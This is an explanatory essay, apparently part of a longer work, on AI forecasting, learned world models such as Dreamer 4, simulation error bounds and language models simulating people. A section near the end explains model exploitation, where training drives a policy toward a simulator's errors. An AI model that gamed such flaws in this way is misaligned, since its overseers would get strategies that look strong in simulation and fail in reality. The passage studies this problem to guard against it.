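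Language models have improved quickly at forecasting. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions about events whose outcomes are not yet known, so models cannot have memorised the answers. Some of the questions come from prediction markets, and software generates others from databases, including one of armed conflicts, according to the research group Epoch AI. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best models were probably level with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

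Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in this comparison date from a single exercise in 2024, so the models were not competing against people answering the same new questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. Direct contests avoid this problem. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, describes one on the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI programs. The professionals led by 20 points a question in the spring quarter of 2025 and by 0.26 in the summer of 2026. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as 0.26 more than 90% of the time.

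The best individuals may still be ahead, since four of the ten professionals finished above every program. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in August programs held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest. He works with a company that makes one of the programs, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions.

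Forecasters who are good at ordinary questions may not be good at predicting the rare events that matter most in a crisis. Suppose the true risk of war is 4% in each of many crises. A forecaster who always says 4% will beat one who always says 2% by an average of only 0.0004 on the Brier score. It would take about 1,500 independent crises for that advantage to reach two standard errors. Forecasters can build a record on more common events, but we can't tell from that record whose estimate of the risk of nuclear war to believe.

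Governments also need to know what would happen if they acted differently. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI programs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the programs were still behind top superforecasters at this task. Such forecasts are also hard to score. If Kennedy had asked for the risk of war under a blockade, an air strike and an invasion, events could have tested only the blockade forecast, because that was the option he chose.

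Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead about a policy's effect. War may be more likely after a threat because governments make threats in dangerous situations, as in the example of mild and severe crises. Alexander describes a possible remedy in which a program forecasts the outcome for many combinations of circumstances, then compares forecasts that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team but feasible for a program. The comparison works only if the ten include everything important that influenced the choice of policy.

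The institute is testing programs on this kind of question with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and replay it many times to see what each policy would have led to. This provides the missing counterfactuals, but it depends on the game's fixed rules and simulator. In a real crisis, a government could instead ask for forecasts about the next few days under the policy it has chosen, such as whether ships will turn back or whether the rival will reply. It could then check the forecasts against events soon enough to see which forecasters were doing well before the next decision.

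## Learned simulators and general-purpose models as substitutes for known rules

Researchers can replay a game of Freeciv because programmers wrote its rules. Where nobody has written the rules, supporters of transfer suggest that a program could learn a simulator from records of real events, much as MuZero learned a model of Go. Or engineers could start with a general-purpose model already trained on much of what people have written about the world.

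### The era of experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, make the most ambitious version of this case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that a program trained to imitate people cannot go far beyond what people already know, so stronger programs will have to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. They concede that earlier game-playing agents "did not leap the gap" from simulation to reality. Simulated problems have a single, precisely defined reward, while real ones have many rewards that seem ill-defined.

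They propose agents that keep learning for months or years and act through ordinary software, laboratory instruments and sensors. Rewards would come from measurements, such as heart rate, exam results or profit, instead of a person's opinion of an answer. A neural network would combine the measurements into a score that fits the user's goal. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might use heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's later satisfaction would correct the formula. The agent would also learn a world model, which predicts the results of its actions, and would update the model whenever a prediction was wrong.

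A score that users can correct partly addresses the problem of undefined goals. This works for fitness, where a bad formula does little harm in a month and the user can tell that something is wrong. It is poorly suited to a nuclear crisis because the correction may come after the war, and Kennedy's advisers would have disagreed about what feedback to give.

The supply of experience varies just as much. A fitness program with a million users, each of whom tries one recommendation a week, collects 52 million results a year, while all the world's governments together face about five international crises. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that physical experience takes time to gather, and give drug trials as an example. They count this as a possible safety benefit because it might slow AI's self-improvement, but it is only a drawback for anyone who hopes to train a program on wars.

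Silver has since left DeepMind and founded a London company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue the idea. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*. Three of the six people it later hired as cofounders had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program. The chipmaker NVIDIA is helping to build the company's training system. In NVIDIA's announcement, Silver said the harder problem of AI is to build systems that "discover new knowledge for themselves".

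Huang and Lin, investors in Ineffable, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the agent will use no human data and will learn from its own actions in "a world built to teach it". However, the agent can learn about real markets or governments only what the builders put into that world. Huang and Lin also suggest that the agent could rediscover language, but as with the Diplomacy programs trained without human games, it would probably not be a language that people speak. Ineffable's approach therefore looks more promising for science and mathematics than for negotiation.

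FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* found no paper, demonstration or benchmark from Ineffable Intelligence, so there are no results to judge the company by yet. Its median forecast for a first public result is November 2027, and it gives a 51% chance that the first headline result will involve games or simulated environments.

### Practising inside a learned model

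Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 was trained to play Minecraft inside a learned simulator, without interacting with the game itself during training (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). Minecraft is a video game in which players gather materials and build things in a world made of blocks. The goal was to find a diamond, which requires a long series of steps, including making a stone pickaxe and then an iron one. Experienced players need about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to do this.

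The program learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, or about 183 million frames at 20 frames a second. Each frame was paired with the player's action. Training had three stages.

1. One network learned to compress each frame into a short list of numbers. A second network, the world model, learned to predict the next compressed frame from the previous ones and the player's actions. It did this by restoring frames that the researchers had corrupted with random noise. To imagine a new frame, it starts with pure noise and cleans it up in four steps.
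2. The program learned to imitate the players' actions and to predict when a player would complete one of 20 tasks, which counted as a reward.
3. The program practised in imagination. Starting from a recorded moment, its policy chose an action, the world model produced the next frame, and the two continued in turn. A value function estimated the rewards that would follow after the imagined sequence ended. Actions that led to more than the value function expected became more likely, and the rest became less likely. A penalty kept the policy close to the imitation learned in the second stage, much as Diplodocus stayed close to human play in Diplomacy.

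Hafner and colleagues then tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 hour-long games of real Minecraft. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found a diamond in 0.7%. No earlier program had found one after learning only from recordings. OpenAI's best earlier program of this kind learned from about 100 times as much data and rarely got beyond making sticks.

Seven diamonds in 1,000 games is still far below human play. Dreamer 4's predecessor (*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, 2023) practised in the game itself for 100 million steps and found diamonds in every training run without human data. This suggests that practice in the real environment still helps a great deal, although the comparison is loose because the predecessor had simpler controls and needed to succeed only once per run.

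A human player also tried 16 tasks inside the world model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14. The player completed only five in the best competing model, partly because that model filled the scene with large structures after the player had placed a few blocks. Dreamer 4's model has a memory of 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed spontaneously. Such errors matter more in a campaign that lasts for months than in a short task such as digging a pit.

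### How much small errors can cost

A standard result called the simulation lemma puts an upper bound on the damage that an inaccurate model can do. Suppose a program receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, and a reward t steps away is multiplied by gᵗ, where g is the discount factor. If g is 0.99, a program that always receives 1 has a total value of 1 / (1 − g), or 100.

Now let e be the most by which the model's probabilities for the next situation can differ from the true ones, adding up all the differences. If something is certain to keep working and the model gives it a 0.5% chance of breaking, the two differences of 0.005 add up to 0.01. If the rewards themselves are correct, the model can misjudge the value of a policy by at most

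g · e / (2(1 − g)²)

At each step, the model puts at most e/2 of the probability in the wrong place. A wrong place can throw the estimate off by at most the whole scale, 1 / (1 − g), and this is multiplied by g because the error begins one step later. Adding up these errors over all future steps, with later ones discounted, multiplies the limit by another 1 / (1 − g). With g = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the limit is 49.5 on a scale of 0 to 100.

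In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) show that the error can never get that large. The usual argument counts the model's full probability of going wrong at every step, even though a simulated future that has already left the true path cannot leave it again. They derive the exact worst case, shown in the last column.

| g | e | Highest possible value | Simulation lemma | Exact worst case |
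|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 100 | 4.95 | 4.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 100 | 495 | 83.2 |

Their worst-case example can be pictured as a machine that pays 1 at every step forever. The model includes a 0.5% chance per step that the machine breaks down for good, so it values the machine at 66.9 instead of its true value of 100. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the real machine can break down at that rate and the model leaves this out, the program will value it at 100 when it is worth 66.9.

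Most models do much better than this, because the worst case requires every error to push in the same direction and be irreversible. In a cooling plant, a wrong prediction about one temperature usually leads to a situation almost as good as the predicted one, and the next sensor reading corrects it. Wars and bankruptcies are closer to the worst case. A crisis model that omits a 0.5% daily risk of nuclear war makes only a small error each day, but the damage from such a war would be permanent.

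### Why training finds the errors

The lemma applies to a policy chosen in advance. Training selects the policy that performs best in the model, which can be the one whose value the model overestimates most. Lobel and Parr note that the resulting loss can be up to twice the error for a single policy, because the model may both underestimate the value of the best policy and overestimate the value of the one selected.

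Suppose the true values of 1,000 policies have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the model scores each policy with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 3 points. The policy with the highest score will typically appear to be about 10.2 points better than average, but only about 1.0 of those points will be real. The rest is model error, which would average zero for a policy picked at random.

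Reinforcement learning searches more thoroughly than picking the best of 1,000, because it keeps changing the policy in whatever direction raises the score. The resulting strategy can depend mainly on a flaw that random play would never reach, as happened with the 10-cent pricing mistake in the hedging simulator. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls this model exploitation and warns that errors can also accumulate over a long imagined sequence.

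*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it rates one policy above another when the reverse is true in reality, and proves that this is very hard to rule out. If the program can adjust its probabilities freely, even within a small range, the only models that avoid the problem are those that give every policy the same value or rank all policies exactly as reality does. Any other model must rank some pair backwards, rather than merely failing to tell some policies apart.

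The theorem doesn't establish how many pairs the model gets wrong or how serious the mistakes are. They may be minor, since a program loses little by confusing two policies that are almost equally good. The paper also derives a "safe horizon", a length of planning within which the model can cause only small mistakes of this kind.

Engineers can keep a program away from a simulator's errors by keeping it close to the data, as Dreamer 4's penalty does. But this limits originality, and a strong penalty for unusual moves would have discouraged AlphaGo's move 37. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) instead treats simulator training as a contest with a policy that searches for the simulator's largest errors. This can make the simulator more accurate where it matters, but establishing the right predictions still requires real data. A trading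 firm can collect that data by placing small orders, but a government has no comparable way to test predictions about nuclear war.

### Language models as simulated people

Simulators of markets, wars and negotiations have to predict a great deal of human behaviour. Language models are trained on a vast amount of text describing how people behave, so several teams have tested whether these models can simulate people.

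The largest effort is Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. For people whose choices were not in its training data, Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice they actually made, compared with 57% for specialised psychological models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur also made good predictions when the researchers changed an experiment's story or added an option.

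Llama, with only general knowledge, did about as well as the psychologists' models. Centaur did better because it was also trained on millions of recorded choices from similar experiments. Jeffrey Bowers and other critics then tested Centaur outside the usual range and found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory task where people manage about seven. This suggests that it had learned the patterns in people's answers without the limits that produce them.

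Predicting a particular person is harder than predicting a group. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments with about 105,000 American participants. Its predictions of the average effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects. They were no less accurate for unpublished studies, which could not have been in its training data. A year later Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of individual Americans from their answers to hundreds of questions, then compared the twins with the real people in 19 new studies. The twins were about 75% accurate, but the correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was only about 0.2.

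These two figures can both be true. If most people answer 4 on a five-point scale, a program that always answers 4 will usually be right or nearly right, but its answers don't distinguish one person from another. Twins given only a person's age, income and similar facts were just as accurate, although the extra detail improved the correlation. An advertiser can work with averages, but a government in a crisis needs to predict one leader, who is unlikely to be average.

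Strategic choices add another difficulty because each player is also predicting the others. In a game devised by the economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20. Among 108 students, 32% asked for 17, 30% for 18, 12% for 19 and 6% for 20. In a 2025 paper, Yuan Gao, Dokyun Lee and colleagues tested a range of language models on this game, and nearly all the methods they tried failed to reproduce the human pattern. The models' answers also changed with the language of the prompt and the role the model was given.

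The table shows what could happen to a program that trained against simulated players who always asked for 19.

| Request | Average result against the simulated players | Average result against the students |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 17 | 23.0 |
| 18 | 38 | 20.4 |
| 19 | 19 | 20.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 20.0 |

The program would learn to ask for 18 shekels, with a predicted payoff of 38. Against the students it would average 20.4, less than the 23.0 it could have averaged by asking for 17, and more training would only reinforce the error.

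Newer models may imitate people better than the ones in these studies, and records of real players would help, as they did for Centaur and Diplodocus. Where such records exist, poor imitation is mostly an implementation barrier. But nobody has records of thousands of leaders facing the same crisis, and the 2024 crisis simulations suggested that a model may not even distinguish pacifists from sociopaths.

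### What broad knowledge can replace

Supporters of general-purpose models can reply that people don't need thousands of crises to learn from either. An experienced diplomat has seen a few crises and read about many more, and has also read history, economics and psychology that no crisis dataset contains. A language model has read far more than any diplomat, and forecasting contests show that it can use this reading to estimate the probabilities of future events well.

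Hafner and colleagues compared Dreamer 4 with an agent built on Gemma 3, a general model that Google had trained on much more data. Both agents learned from the same Minecraft recordings, so the comparison is a controlled test of how much general knowledge helps. General knowledge did help, since the Gemma agent did considerably better than one trained from scratch by imitation. But the Gemma agent made an iron pickaxe in only 11% of games, compared with 29% for Dreamer 4. Part of that gap came from Dreamer 4's practice in imagination, and part came from its world model, which was a better starting point for imitation than Gemma.

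Another of their experiments shows what kind of knowledge transfers. Minecraft has two regions, the Nether and the End, that look nothing like its main world. The researchers trained the world model on videos of all three but included the players' actions only for the main world. Its predictions of what actions would do in the other two regions still achieved 76% to 80% of the accuracy gained by training on all the actions, so it had apparently learned something general about what the controls do. An earlier version trained without any videos of the Nether made poor predictions there, despite having trained on forests and deserts.

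The same division applies to a crisis. A general model can learn that blockades give both sides time to think and that leaders often need a way to back down without embarrassment, and it can apply these lessons to a country that appears in no crisis dataset. But in October 1962 it could not have revealed the Soviet short-range warheads in Cuba, because no document available to the Americans mentioned them. It might have assigned their presence a sensible probability, as a careful adviser would, which would have been useful but still a matter of judgement.

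Broad knowledge can also be wrong in ways that a small dataset won't correct. Suppose a model estimates from history that a certain policy leads to war 3% of the time, and gives that estimate the weight of 100 observed cases. After 20 more crises without a war, the estimate falls to 2.5% (3 / 120). If the next crisis differs in a way nobody has recorded, and its true risk is 14%, the model will place high confidence in an estimate that is far too low.

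Silver and Sutton make a similar point about all human data. They write that an agent trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. Correcting such errors took experiments. This is a good reason to doubt that learning from text alone is enough, but it also counts against their own proposal where experiments are impossible. For example, a program could not have rerun the Cuban crisis to uncover the secret missile trade.

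Many missing facts are easier to obtain, and a general model could help decide which ones are worth the effort. In the border dispute described earlier, a model cannot infer from history how likely the rival is to be resolute. But it could help identify a fact to check, such as whether the rival has called up its reserves, as a resolute government probably would have done by now.

In markets, traders can earn less from general knowledge when other traders have it too. If every large fund runs a similar model, prices will reflect the model's conclusions almost at once, and to outperform its rivals a fund will again need information that their models lack.
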